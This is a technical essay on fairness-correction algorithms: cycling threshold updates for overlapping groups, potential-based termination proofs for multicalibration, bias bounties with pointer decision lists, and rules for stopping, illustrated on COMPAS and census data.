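In an invented example, groups A and B overlap. Of the people whose true label is negative, 100 are only in A, 100 are in both groups, 100 are only in B, and 100 are in neither. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 20 of those only in A, 30 in both, 50 only in B, and 20 in neither. At 0.6, it would flag 10 only in A, 10 in both, and 30 only in B. The loop checks only A and B and corrects gaps in either direction. Each correction gives every member of one group the same new threshold, chosen so that the group's false positive rate matches the rate outside it.

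| Latest correction | Flagged, A only | Flagged, both | Flagged, B only | Flagged, neither | FPR, A | FPR, outside A | FPR, B | FPR, outside B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 25% | 35% | 40% | 20% |
| B to 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| A to 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| B to 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

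B's false positive rate starts 20 points too high, so the loop raises B's threshold to 0.6. This also removes 20 false positives from A, which leaves A's rate 10 points too low. To bring A up to 25%, the loop sets A's threshold to 0.5, which overwrites the 0.6 for people who belong to both groups. B's rate is then 10 points too high, and when the loop corrects it, the thresholds return to what they were two steps earlier. The loop alternates between these two sets of thresholds forever, changing the decisions for 20 people who belong to both groups each time.

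Equal rates are possible here. With a separate threshold for each cell, the classifier could flag 20 people in every cell, and all the rates would be 20%. People in both groups would need a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, and people only in B would need one above 0.6. The update rule prevents this. With 20 people flagged in the "neither" cell, A and B can both match their complements only if the classifier also flags 20 people in the shared cell. The loop always flags either 10 or 30 people in that cell, because they get the threshold of whichever group it corrected last.

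A program can easily detect a cycle by recording each set of thresholds and checking for repeats. The quantile rule takes its thresholds from a finite list of scores, so a loop that always makes the same choice in the same situation must eventually stop or return to an earlier set of thresholds.

### Corrections in one direction

One way to end the cycle is to correct only rates that are too high. The loop then stops after B's first correction, with A still 10 points below its complement. That may be acceptable if a positive decision is harmful, since the lower rate favors A. However, if A is women, the same gap makes men's rate 10 points too high. If the scan can also select men, it would flag them next, and the loop would raise their threshold.

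Even so, a loop that corrects only high rates must end if it uses the same people throughout. Each correction reduces the number of false positives in the chosen group and changes no decisions outside it, so the total falls by at least one. Overwriting may flag some members of the group again, but the group's total still falls. COMPAS starts with 1,282 false positives, so an FPR loop with λ = 0 can make at most 1,282 corrections. Menghani and colleagues' termination proof covers only the adjustments inside a scan, while this argument covers the corrections themselves. The argument doesn't apply to the cycle above, because correcting A adds 20 false positives and the total alternates between 80 and 100.

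A stricter rule never lowers anyone's threshold, so people whose threshold is already higher than the one a new correction would set keep it. The same count shows that this loop must end, and no group's FPR can rise along the way.

The drawback of this rule is levelling down. After B's first correction, the classifier flags only 10 people in the shared cell, and the rule can never raise that number. The highest common rate it can then reach for A, B and their complements is 15%, with 60 false positives in total. A separate threshold for each cell would have allowed a common rate of 20%, with 80 false positives. The 15% rate would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more true positives.

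*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in an earlier method for setting thresholds in overlapping groups. That method finds a threshold for each group separately and gives people in several groups the most cautious of their groups' thresholds, so it systematically overshoots its target.

### How a potential proves that a loop ends

The loop must settle if it has a potential, meaning a bounded quantity that every correction lowers by at least some minimum amount. The total number of false positives is a potential only when all the corrections move thresholds in the same direction. Multicalibration has a potential that works for corrections in both directions, but it corrects scores instead of thresholds.

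Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a requirement that scores match outcome frequencies at every score level in every listed group. The groups may overlap. Their algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5 and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the members of one group whose scores lie in the same narrow band.
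2. Compare their average score with the share of them for whom the outcome occurs.
3. If the difference is larger than the tolerance, add it to all their scores, and cut off any score that goes below 0 or above 1.
4. Stop when no sufficiently large band in any group needs a correction.

Each such patch can disturb another group's calibration, as in the cycle. But it also brings the scores closer to the outcomes overall. Suppose a patch covers n people, and let r be the outcome minus the score for each of them. The patch adds the average of r, written δ, to every score. The total squared error then falls by

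Σr² − Σ(r − δ)² = 2δΣr − nδ² = nδ²

because Σr equals nδ. Cutting off scores outside the range from 0 to 1 can only reduce the error further. For example, if 50 people have a score of 0.6 and 20 of them reoffend, δ is −0.2 and the squared error falls by 50 × 0.04 = 2.

If every patch moves scores by at least ε and covers at least a share w of the N people, each patch lowers the squared error by at least ε²wN. If every score starts at 0.5, the error starts at N/4. It can't go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²w) patches. On COMPAS, the starting error would be 7,214/4, or about 1,803. If each patch covered at least 100 defendants and moved their scores by at least 0.1, it would lower the error by at least 1, so there could be at most 1,803 patches.

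*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) explains that the bound on the number of rounds depends only on the calibration error one is willing to accept, not on how many groups are on the list, and that most of the computing time goes into finding violations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that this search can be very hard when the list is long. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) uses the same potential to show that a predictor needs less data if it starts close to the best possible one.

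When the algorithm reuses data, each patch also determines which bands it checks next, so the loop can end on the data it has seen and still be wrong about new people. To limit this risk, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have the algorithm submit its current average for each band and receive a corrected value only if that average is far off. The answers include random noise so that they reveal little about any one person in the data.

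#### Calibrated scores and unequal error rates

Multicalibration does not equalise FPRs, because calibrated scores still give unequal error rates when groups differ in risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. With a threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 100% in A and 0% in B, but nobody could have picked out A's two dry days in advance.

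They accept that equalising error rates can be justified as a deliberate correction for past discrimination, and suggest applying this correction to scores that are already multicalibrated.

Multicalibration also comes with a guarantee about accuracy that threshold corrections lack. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it increases squared error very little, if at all, and that any large change it makes to the scores reduces that error.

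### Thresholds aimed at a fixed rate

A similar proof works for thresholds if the target FPR is fixed in advance. Jung and colleagues developed it for conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. It carries over because in both cases a fixed share of a group's scores must lie above a threshold. For FPRs, these are the scores of group members whose true label is negative.

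The potential is called pinball loss. For a true negative with score s, a threshold t and a target FPR of r, it is

(1 − r) × (s − t) if s is above t, and r × (t − s) otherwise

With a target of 20%, a small increase in the threshold lowers the loss by 0.8 times the increase for each person above the threshold and raises the loss by 0.2 times the increase for each person below it. The two effects balance when 20% of people are above the threshold. In general, as the threshold rises, the average loss falls at a rate equal to the FPR minus the target.

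For example, B's first correction raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers its FPR from 40% to 20%. With a target of 20%, the loss falls at a rate of 0.2 at first and 0 at the end. If the scores between the two thresholds are evenly spread, the average rate is 0.1, and the loss falls by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per true negative in B.

Jung and colleagues prove that closing a gap g always lowers the group's average loss by at least g²/(2ρ), where ρ limits how tightly scores can cluster. If at most 2% of the true negatives in any cell have scores within any interval of width 0.01, ρ is 2. The average loss is always between 0 and 1, so if every corrected group contains at least half of the true negatives and has a gap of at least 5 points, there can be at most 3,200 corrections.

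The limit on clustering matters for data such as the COMPAS ratings, where many people share a score. A tiny change in the threshold can then shift the false positive rate by several points while hardly lowering the loss. Jung and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to separate tied scores.

#### Why the update must be a shift

A fixed target alone does not prevent the cycle. Suppose the target is 20% for both groups, but the loop still overwrites thresholds. To meet the target, B needs a threshold of 0.6, and A needs one between 0.5 and 0.6 that flags 40 of its members. At most 20 of those 40 can be people only in A, so at least 20 must be in both groups, and B's FPR is then at least 25%. Resetting B to 0.6 leaves only 10 of the people in both groups flagged, so A's FPR falls to 15% or less and the cycle starts again.

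The proof requires the loop to add the same amount to each group member's existing threshold, rather than give every member the same threshold. (The loop can also correct only those members who currently share a threshold, as in Jung and colleagues' algorithm BatchMVP.) Adding the same amount preserves the differences that earlier corrections created, whereas setting a single new threshold can raise the pinball loss by discarding them.

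Jung and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the loop. Their algorithm BatchGCP gives each group an adjustment, adds up the adjustments for all the groups a person belongs to, and chooses the values that minimise the total pinball loss. At the minimum, a small change to any one group's adjustment leaves the loss unchanged, so every group's rate is on target. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) presents a version that also includes a common adjustment for everyone. This is a single convex problem that standard software can solve efficiently.

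In Jung and colleagues' experiments on census data from ten US states, both algorithms took only a few seconds on tens of thousands of people. They came much closer to the target in each group than a single threshold or the method that always picks the most cautious threshold. An auditor with a fixed target and a manageable list of groups has little reason to correct the groups one at a time.

#### Why a moving target is different

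Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, give a general version of the proof. It covers any error measure that depends on a person's own prediction and outcome, if a suitable potential exists. The potential is roughly the quantity whose slope is the error, as squared error is for calibration and pinball loss is for a fixed FPR. If the loop corrects every violation larger than ε, it ends after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance allows four times as many. (The proof overstates the drop from each round by a factor of two, which does not affect this relationship.)

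The correction loop usually sets a group's target to the false positive rate of everyone outside the group, which depends on their thresholds. In the cycle, A's target is 25% and B's is 20%, and each target has its own pinball loss. Correcting A lowers the loss for the 25% target but can raise the loss for the 20% target. Because the corrections lower different losses, the decreases don't accumulate, and the loop can return to where it started.

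Shifting thresholds instead of overwriting them can still help. In the example, suppose that after B's first correction the loop lowers every threshold in A by the same amount, which flags 10 more people in each of A's two cells. A, B and both complements then have an FPR of 25%, and the loop stops. But this result depends on the example's numbers, and the fixed-target proof does not guarantee it.

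The comparison can fit into Deng and colleagues' framework if the loop changes both sides at once. If a group's FPR is too high, the loop raises its members' thresholds by a small step and lowers everyone else's, sizing the steps so that the average threshold stays the same. The potential is then the average amount by which people's thresholds exceed their scores, counting anyone who scores above their threshold as zero. It falls with each small step, as long as scores do not cluster too tightly. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) lists equal FPRs among the goals that the framework covers. However, lowering thresholds outside the group wrongly flags more people there, which the one-directional loop avoids.

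*Fair Risk Control* (2024) broadens the definition further by letting the error measure depend on the whole distribution of people and predictions. The measure can therefore include the rate for a group's complement, but proving that the loop ends would still require a potential function.

For an auditor who wants to change one group at a time, the simplest solution is to choose a target before the first correction, such as the population's original false positive rate, and keep it fixed. This works even if not everyone agrees that the target is the right one.

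### Which quantities can be repaired

In *The Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) identify which quantities a predictor can match in every group at every predicted level. Under mild technical conditions, these are the elicitable quantities, meaning those that can be found by minimising an average loss. Examples include averages, which minimise squared error, and quantiles, which minimise pinball loss.

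Variance does not qualify. Suppose the outcome is always 0 for half of the population and always 1 for the other half. Each person's outcome has zero variance, so a perfect predictor predicts zero for everyone. But the people with that prediction are the whole population, and the variance of their outcomes is 0.25. The perfect predictor therefore fails the calibration test, and patching would not help.

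The underlying condition is that combining two groups with the same value of a statistic must produce a group with that value. The false positive rate meets this condition. If 20% of the true negatives in each of two separate groups score above 0.6, then 20% of those in the combined group do too. Variance doesn't meet it, because two groups with zero variance can have different averages, which gives the combined group a variance above zero. Noarov and Roth show that variance can still be corrected together with the average, since knowing the average separates the two groups.

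The general algorithm rounds predictions to a grid, and each update patches the predictions for the group and grid value with the largest weighted error. The number of updates before it stops is proportional to the square of the number of grid values and to the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. A finer grid gives a more precise result but may take much longer.

This result supports using a fixed FPR, since choosing a threshold to meet it means finding a quantile of the actual negatives' scores. It does not show whether a loop can close the gap between a group and its complement, because that gap depends on both.

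### Averaging over the cycle

Kearns and colleagues use a method that doesn't need the loop to settle. They treat fairness as a zero-sum game between a Learner, which chooses classifiers, and an Auditor, which chooses subgroups to penalise. In each round, the Learner chooses classifiers that do well against all the Auditor's past choices combined, with some random noise added. The Auditor then chooses the subgroup with roughly the worst violation.

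The two players may keep changing their choices, as players of rock-paper-scissors do, while the average of their choices over all the rounds converges. The noise keeps the Learner's regret low, which means that its average result is almost as good as that of the best single classifier in hindsight. If the Auditor also responds well, the averages approach an equilibrium in which neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

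Averaging helps less in the two-group cycle, where the updates don't have this property. If the classifier used one of the two alternating sets of thresholds at random, the FPR would be 20% in A and 25% outside A, and 25% in B and 20% outside B. The largest gap would shrink from 10 points to 5, but running the loop longer would not eliminate it.

The method also requires the Learner to train new classifiers rather than adjust the thresholds of an existing one. The result is a random mixture of classifiers, which makes individual decisions as arbitrary as randomized thresholds do. The guarantee applies to the average across rounds, so anyone who uses only the last round's classifier loses it.

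### Where a settled loop ends up

A bound on the number of rounds shows that a loop ends, but not which scores it ends with. Ye and Li address this for multicalibration boosting (MCBoost), a family of algorithms that repeatedly find and correct the worst violation. The family includes BatchGCP and BatchMVP.

The main result for MCBoost is that it approaches the predictor closest to the best possible one, among all those it can build by adding up the available corrections. The loss determines what "closest" means, which for squared error is ordinary distance. An auditor who can adjust only whole groups will therefore reach a different limit from one who can also adjust score bands within each group, and running more rounds won't make up for the missing corrections.

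Ye and Li also study how fast the loss approaches its limit. If the slope of the loss changes smoothly, progress can keep slowing. Under the stronger assumption that the loss is steep wherever it is far above its minimum, the remaining excess shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If that factor is one half, ten rounds would remove 99.9% of the excess. They also warn that running a loop to its limit can make predictions worse, so early stopping matters.

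#### The order of corrections

If the auditor can adjust only whole groups and the loss is squared error, the order of the corrections affects how quickly the loop settles but not where it settles. The order can matter more when corrections depend on the current scores. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives a small example with three equally common types of case.

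| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Starting score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Final score, one listed group (types 1 and 2) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Final score after also listing everyone as a group | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Final score, same two groups in a better order | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

With only the first group listed, the algorithm corrects types 1 and 2 and leaves type 3 alone. Adding a group that contains everyone allows another correction. Types 1 and 3 share a score of 0.2, but their average true probability is 0.8. Raising both to 0.8 gives the largest immediate drop in squared error, so the greedy algorithm does this first. All three types then have the same score, and the remaining errors are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

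The average squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.24 after this correction, compared with 0.05 when the algorithm had only one group to check. Correcting type 1, then type 3, then type 2 would have reduced it to zero.

The loose tolerance is only part of the problem. With no tolerance at all, the greedy algorithm would continue to scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. These are perfectly calibrated for both groups, but the distance is still 0.17. The original scores distinguished type 1 from type 2, and the first correction erased that difference. Correcting either group cannot restore it, because each group contains both types.

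Such harm is not inevitable. Fedorova and colleagues also predicted whether a language model's answers were correct, first with groups based on the question's topic and then with additional groups based on the model's written reasoning. The additional groups reduced squared error on new data in all four datasets, by 4.5% to 15.0%.

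## Updates that protect groups already corrected

A loop that overwrites thresholds must still end if every correction reduces the classifier's overall error by some minimum amount. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) presents an algorithm based on this rule, with an added step that stops later corrections from undoing earlier ones.

A bias bounty rewards outsiders for finding groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who find security flaws. Twitter ran one for a week in 2021, with written entries and human judges. In 2022 a nonprofit offered $6,000 for the best model for labelling faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025). Globus-Harris and colleagues designed a bounty that a computer can judge, in which every winning entry automatically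 corrects the model.

### Proposals and the decision list

A proposal consists of a group and a better rule for its members. The rule can be a new model or just a new threshold. A better rule shows that the errors are avoidable. If a face recognition system does badly on blurry photographs, for example, but every other system does too, there is nothing to correct. The participant has to define the group, instead of submitting a collection of bad decisions, so that the organiser can check the claim on people the participant has never seen.

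The organiser accepts a proposal if the group's share of the population, multiplied by the reduction in its error rate, is at least ε. Suppose ε is 1%. A rule that lowers the error rate from 25% to 20% for a fifth of the population just passes, because 0.2 × 5 percentage points is 1 point. A group with 4% of the population would need its error rate to fall by 25 points.

An accepted proposal goes to the top of a decision list, which the program checks in order. The program applies the rule for the first group on the list that a person belongs to, or the original model if the person belongs to none of them. Someone in several groups therefore gets the newest of those groups' rules, just as in a loop that overwrites thresholds. Tosh and Hsu (2021) independently developed the same method, which they called Prepend, in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group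 learning*.

Because the test is based on accuracy, all three of the earlier threshold changes by race on COMPAS would fail it at an ε of 1%. Raising only the threshold for Black defendants lowers overall error by 0.2 percentage points, and the other two changes increase it.

The organiser can weight the two kinds of error differently. If a missed reoffender counts half as much as a false positive, the change for Black defendants lowers the average loss by 1.4 points and passes. Counting only false positives would not work because, as *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) points out, a classifier can avoid them all by never flagging anyone.

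### Why the list stays short

Let μ be the group's share of the population and Δ the reduction in its error rate. The new rule changes no decisions outside the group, so overall error falls by exactly μΔ, which is at least ε. If the original model's error is ℓ, the error after T accepted proposals is at most ℓ − Tε. It can't be negative, so

T ≤ ℓ/ε

A starting error of 20% and an ε of 1% therefore allow at most 20 updates. The updates can't cycle because each one lowers overall error, which acts as the potential.

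In practice the organiser can only estimate the improvement from a sample. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore assume that an accepted proposal actually reduces overall error by at least ε/2, which doubles the limit to 40 in this example. By the same reasoning, if bounty rewards are proportional to μΔ, the organiser can calculate the largest possible total payment in advance.

When the proposals stop, the organiser can't tell whether the model is close to the best possible one or the participants just can't find a way to improve it.

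### How an update undoes an earlier repair

Overall error can fall without falling for every group. Suppose 400 people are divided into four cells of 100, made up of those only in group A, those only in group B, those in both groups and those in neither. The original threshold is 0.5, and the organiser accepts any proposal that removes at least four errors, equal to 1% of the population.

| Version | Latest change | Errors, A only | Errors, both | Errors, B only | Errors, neither | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Overall error |
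|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | A to 0.6 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 20% | 27.5% | 20% |
| 2 | B to 0.7 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 12.5% | 15% | 13.75% |
| 3 | B to 0.8 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | A back to version 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

The change from version 2 to version 3 helps B as a whole and reduces overall error, so it passes the test. But a threshold of 0.8 is too high for people in both groups. Their errors double from 10 to 20, and A's error rate rises from 12.5% to 17.5%.

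Reapplying A's old threshold of 0.6 would raise A's error rate back to the 20% of version 1, because A has since benefited from B's threshold of 0.7. A's best result so far came from a combination of two rules that nobody proposed for A.

*ShakyPrepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a simulation in which updating one group improves the total error but can harm a smaller group that overlaps with it. Choosing the algorithm's settings by the worst-off group's error made the algorithm more conservative, and it often skipped the harmful update. This worked with 26,000 training records, but with 260 the worst-off group's error was too noisy to rely on.

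### Repairs that point back

Globus-Harris and colleagues instead accept the update and then repair the damage:

1. Keep every earlier version of the model and the definition of every group in the list.
2. After each update, test every earlier version on every group already in the list.
3. If an earlier version beats the current one by enough to pass the usual test, add an entry at the head of the list that sends the group's members to that version.
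4. Repeat the tests, because a repair can harm another group, and stop when no earlier version passes.

In the example, A has 60 errors under version 0, 40 under version 1, 25 under version 2 and 35 under version 3. Returning A to version 2 removes ten errors, so the repair passes. B also benefits, because people in both groups return to a threshold of 0.7 while those only in B keep 0.8. The four cells end up with four different thresholds, although each proposal covered the whole of A or the whole of B.

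The program doesn't need to copy version 2, because all of that version's entries are still further down the list. The new entry points to where version 2 begins, and Globus-Harris and colleagues call the result a pointer decision list. Each repair has to reduce overall error by as much as any other update, so repairs count towards the same limit and the list stays short.

After the repairs, each listed group's error rate is at most ε/μ above the lowest rate it had under any earlier version. This allows a rise of 2 points for A, which contains half the population, but 20 points for a group with 5% of the population, which gives that group hardly any protection. A smaller ε gives small groups a stronger guarantee, but the organiser needs more data to check the proposals.

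### What happened on census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the algorithm on 2018 US census data, predicting employment in New York, income in Oregon, health coverage in Texas and travel time to work in Florida. They defined 11 groups by race, sex and age and introduced them one at a time. For each group, they trained a decision tree on its members alone and proposed it as the new rule. They accepted any tree that reduced the group's error on the 20% of the data held out for checking.

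Once a group was on the list, its error never rose on the checking data. This is weak evidence, because the program used the same data to decide which updates and repairs to accept. The gains were also easier to achieve than in practice, since the original model was deliberately crude and based each prediction on only one question about each person.

Repairs were "rather common". In the New York list, the latest repairs for Black people, Native Americans and people of "some other race" all pointed to the version created when older people were added to the list. That version was more accurate for each of these groups than the tree trained only on that group, so reapplying the old trees would have increased errors for all three.

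In Oregon, the error rate for the group that combined Native Americans, Native Alaskans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders rose significantly when the program added young and middle-aged people to its list. The combined group was not yet on the list, so nothing protected it. It had only 552 members among 21,918 people, with about 110 of them in the checking data, so a few people could noticeably change its error rate.

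An auditor could avoid such gaps in protection by listing every group of interest at the start, even groups that nobody has a better rule for. The limit on the number of updates would still hold, because each repair would have to pass the same test.

The order in which groups joined also affected which trees the program accepted. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the New York task in two orders. In the first, the program accepted the trees for men and for women and rejected those for Asian, white, multiracial and middle-aged people. In the second, it did the reverse.

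They describe the final errors as quite similar, with an overall difference of only 0.04 points. That seems too generous, because they also report a difference of 6.5 points for Black people, or about 310 people in the checking data. But the reported differences can't all be right. Men and women made up 48% and 52% of the data, so their differences of 1.6 and 0.8 points would change overall error by at least 0.3 points. If the figure for Black people is correct, the order mattered for them.

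Globus-Harris and colleagues also tried a program that searches for the group and the better rule together. On income data from 13 states, it stopped finding improvements after two to five rounds. Its errors for the 11 groups averaged 1.8 points higher than those from adding the groups one by one, although it did better for five of them. The groups it found were also hard to describe, which would be a disadvantage if people wanted to dispute the corrections.

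### Trials with students

Eighty-three students in 36 teams tried the method in a class at the University of Pennsylvania in spring 2022. Each team corrected its own copy of a model for one of two census tasks. Teams that combined their own exploration of the data with automated searches reduced errors more than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

One of the most successful teams made 15 updates, which reduced its model's error from 27.96% to 16.68%. The first two, new models for men and for women, brought the error down to 16.98%. The other 13 removed only 0.3 percentage points in total, and none would have passed with an ε of 1%. The last update covered 0.09% of the population. Some of these small gains may not be real, because the students saw the error on the checking data after every attempt, including failed ones.

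In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) ran a larger contest the following year, in which 139 students in 45 teams improved a shared model of people's incomes. The teams submitted 6,914 proposals, almost half of them from one team that automated its submissions and accidentally blocked the queue for everyone else. The organisers accepted 20 proposals from 11 teams.

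The contest is good evidence that repairs matter when different people write the rules. Some later proposals replaced the model for the whole population and improved overall accuracy, but each triggered repairs because earlier rules still worked better for the groups they covered.

The evidence that sharing a model makes it more accurate is much weaker. The shared model's squared error was only 0.01% lower than that of the best team's separate model. The shared model also had a head start, because it was already fairly accurate when it began, while the teams' own models began with a single question.

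The threshold for accepting proposals was hard to set. When the organisers replayed the contest with a higher threshold, the final model was less accurate, and with a lower one it overfitted. Many teams chose groups that face discrimination in pay, but a model may still predict those groups' pay accurately. Proposals that teams found by hand succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 13.6% for automated ones.

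### Protecting groups or equalising them

The repairs limit how far a corrected group's error can rise, but they don't close the gaps between groups. Suppose A's error rate falls from 20% to 10% while B's stays at 18%. Neither group is worse off, but the gap grows from 2 points to 8, and B now has the higher rate. If nobody can find a better rule for B, the only way to close the gap is to raise A's error rate.

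Requiring equal error rates can make every group worse off, which is the main argument for protecting groups instead of equalising them. Diana and colleagues compared the two aims on COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex. They first trained a classifier to minimise the highest group error, an aim called minimax fairness. The worst-off group's error was about 32.5%, and other groups' errors were as low as 29.5%. When they required equal errors, every group's error rose to between 38% and 39%, including that of the group equality was supposed to help. They measured these errors on the training data, and the training methods were approximate, so the exact difference may not hold for new defendants.

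*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends the minimax aim to minimizing the second-highest group error after the highest, then the third-highest, and so on. Unlike a decision list, minimax training can also protect groups without using race or sex in the final decisions, which is an advantage where the law forbids separate cutoffs.

A similar case against equality applies to equalized odds. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), which also provided the earlier census benchmark on threshold optimisation, explains that the classifier must be able to achieve the common pair of rates for every group. The group whose outcomes are hardest to predict therefore limits the classifier's accuracy for everyone.

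Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because equalized odds moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. A bank that knows little about B's members then loses accuracy on A's members too, which gives it a reason to collect better information about B. Under a bias bounty, the bank can leave B's error at 18% if nobody finds a better rule using the existing data. Globus-Harris and colleagues accept that their method can't correct errors caused by missing information or unrepresentative data. They suggest that an error that stays high despite many participants would at least show where to collect more data.

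The incentive is a good reason to require equal rates only if the bank can get better data quickly and bears most of the cost of its mistakes.

Another argument for comparing rates is that a falling error rate can hide a rise in the more harmful kind of mistake. Suppose a group has 50 true negatives and 50 true positives, and a new rule increases false positives from 5 to 10 but reduces missed positives from 15 to 5. The group's error rate falls from 20% to 15%, so the bounty accepts the rule, even though the group's FPR doubles from 10% to 20%. If a false positive means detention, the rule fails to protect the additional people who are wrongly detained. The bounty would reject this rule if it gave false positives more than twice the weight of missed positives.

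For risk assessment and medical diagnosis, protecting groups already corrected seems the better default, as long as errors are weighted by the harm they do. An organiser who also cares about gaps between groups can pay more for proposals that help the group with the highest error, which encourages people to narrow the gap without making any other group worse off.

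## Deciding when to stop

A loop that is certain to end can still stop too early, leaving serious disparities in some groups, or too late, after it has started to correct chance differences. Menghani and colleagues propose repeating the scan until it returns no subgroup. An auditor could instead stop when the top score is no longer significant, when every gap is within a tolerance, after a fixed number of updates, or when validation error stops falling.

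### An empty scan

If the scan covers every subgroup, an empty result means that no subgroup in the data has a higher FPR than λ allows. With λ = 0, this standard is usually too strict. The smallest subgroups are single combinations of attribute values, and any combination with an FPR above the population's has a log-likelihood score above zero, so the scan can return nothing only if every combination has exactly the same FPR. A combination with 7 actual negatives and another with 50 can have equal rates only at 0% or 100%. On COMPAS, which has 144 combinations, a loop that continued until the scan returned nothing would almost certainly have to remove every false positive, and would therefore miss a great many reoffenders.

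The rule therefore needs a minimum score or a λ above zero. None of the runs in which Menghani and colleagues made a correction had satisfied the rule by the third scan. With λ = 3, however, the original COMPAS thresholds would satisfy it despite their racial gap, because the first FPR scan found nothing.

A scan can also miss disparities. Bias Scan can stop at a local maximum, and a scan for high FPRs ignores groups with low TPRs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor. That result concerns scores, not thresholds, but it is a good reason not to treat an empty result from a fast scan as proof that no disparities remain.

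### A top score that is no longer significant

A significance test keeps the loop from correcting most differences that are due to chance. If the classifier treats everyone alike from the start, a test at the 5% level ends the loop immediately 95% of the time.

Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. German Credit has 700 true negatives. A subgroup with 35 of them and an FPR of 45%, in a population with an FPR of 30%, would score 1.7. A search over thousands of subgroups will often find a higher score by chance, so the loop would stop and leave a 15-point gap. With ten times as many people, the same gap would score 17.

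Large datasets have the opposite problem. In a subgroup with a million true negatives, an FPR of 30.5% instead of 30% scores about 60, roughly as much as Black defendants scored on COMPAS before any correction. A loop that stops only when no remaining disparity is statistically significant would set a separate threshold for this subgroup, though few people would want one to correct half a percentage point.

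### Gaps within a tolerance

A tolerance sets the largest acceptable gap. It needs some allowance for small groups because their measured rates vary more by chance. If a group has ten actual negatives and a real FPR of 25%, its measured FPR will be 40% or more about 22% of the time. With 100 actual negatives, the chance is less than 1 in 1,000.

Researchers make this allowance in several ways. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply one tolerance to every group above a minimum size. Globus-Harris and colleagues make the tolerance inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. Guy and colleagues weight each group's calibration gap roughly by the square root of the group's size, and found that their measure became noisy without these weights. The table compares the three approaches for an auditor who would accept a gap of 5 points in a group with 10% of the population.

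| Group's share | One tolerance, minimum share 10% | Tolerance grows with 1/√share | Tolerance grows with 1/share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 2.2 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 1% | No limit | 15.8 points | 50 points |

The square-root version seems the best default, since random error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But none of the versions in the table protects a group with 1% of the population very well, so an auditor worried about a particular small group has to collect more data about it.

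The groups and score bands should also stay the same from round to round. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly corrects insurance premiums. It fixes the grid for its stopping criterion using the original premiums, so later corrections can't move customers into different cells and change the test. Where a cell has few customers, the loop shrinks the correction towards the average for everyone at that premium level. It measures how thin the data are before the first round, so the corrections can't affect the amount of shrinkage.

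### Testing the same data again and again

Every rule so far assumes that the measured gaps are close to the real ones. That assumption becomes less accurate with each round if the loop reuses the same data.

Suppose 50 separate groups each have 100 true negatives and a real FPR of 25%. By chance, the highest measured FPR will typically be about 35%. The loop raises that group's threshold until the measured rate is 25%, which removes 10 of the 35 false positives. The new threshold removes a similar share of false positives among new people, so the group's real FPR falls to about 18%. The correction has created a real gap of 7 points, while the measured gap in the original data is now zero. The next scan picks the group with the next-highest chance result. After enough rounds, the loop has fitted the thresholds to the original data, so no measured disparities remain.

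An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the hypothesis before looking at the data. In the loop, each correction depends on what earlier scans found. The randomization test accounts for the search within one scan, but it does not repeat the earlier corrections.

#### What a reusable holdout set requires

A holdout set avoids the problem at first, but each answer reveals something about the people in the set, which participants can exploit in later proposals. Globus-Harris and colleagues limit this information by telling participants only whether the program accepted their proposal. It accepts a proposal if the measured improvement, weighted by the group's share as before, is at least 3ε/4. If every measurement is within ε/4 of the true value, each accepted proposal lowers overall error by at least ε/2, and no rejected proposal would have lowered it by more than ε.

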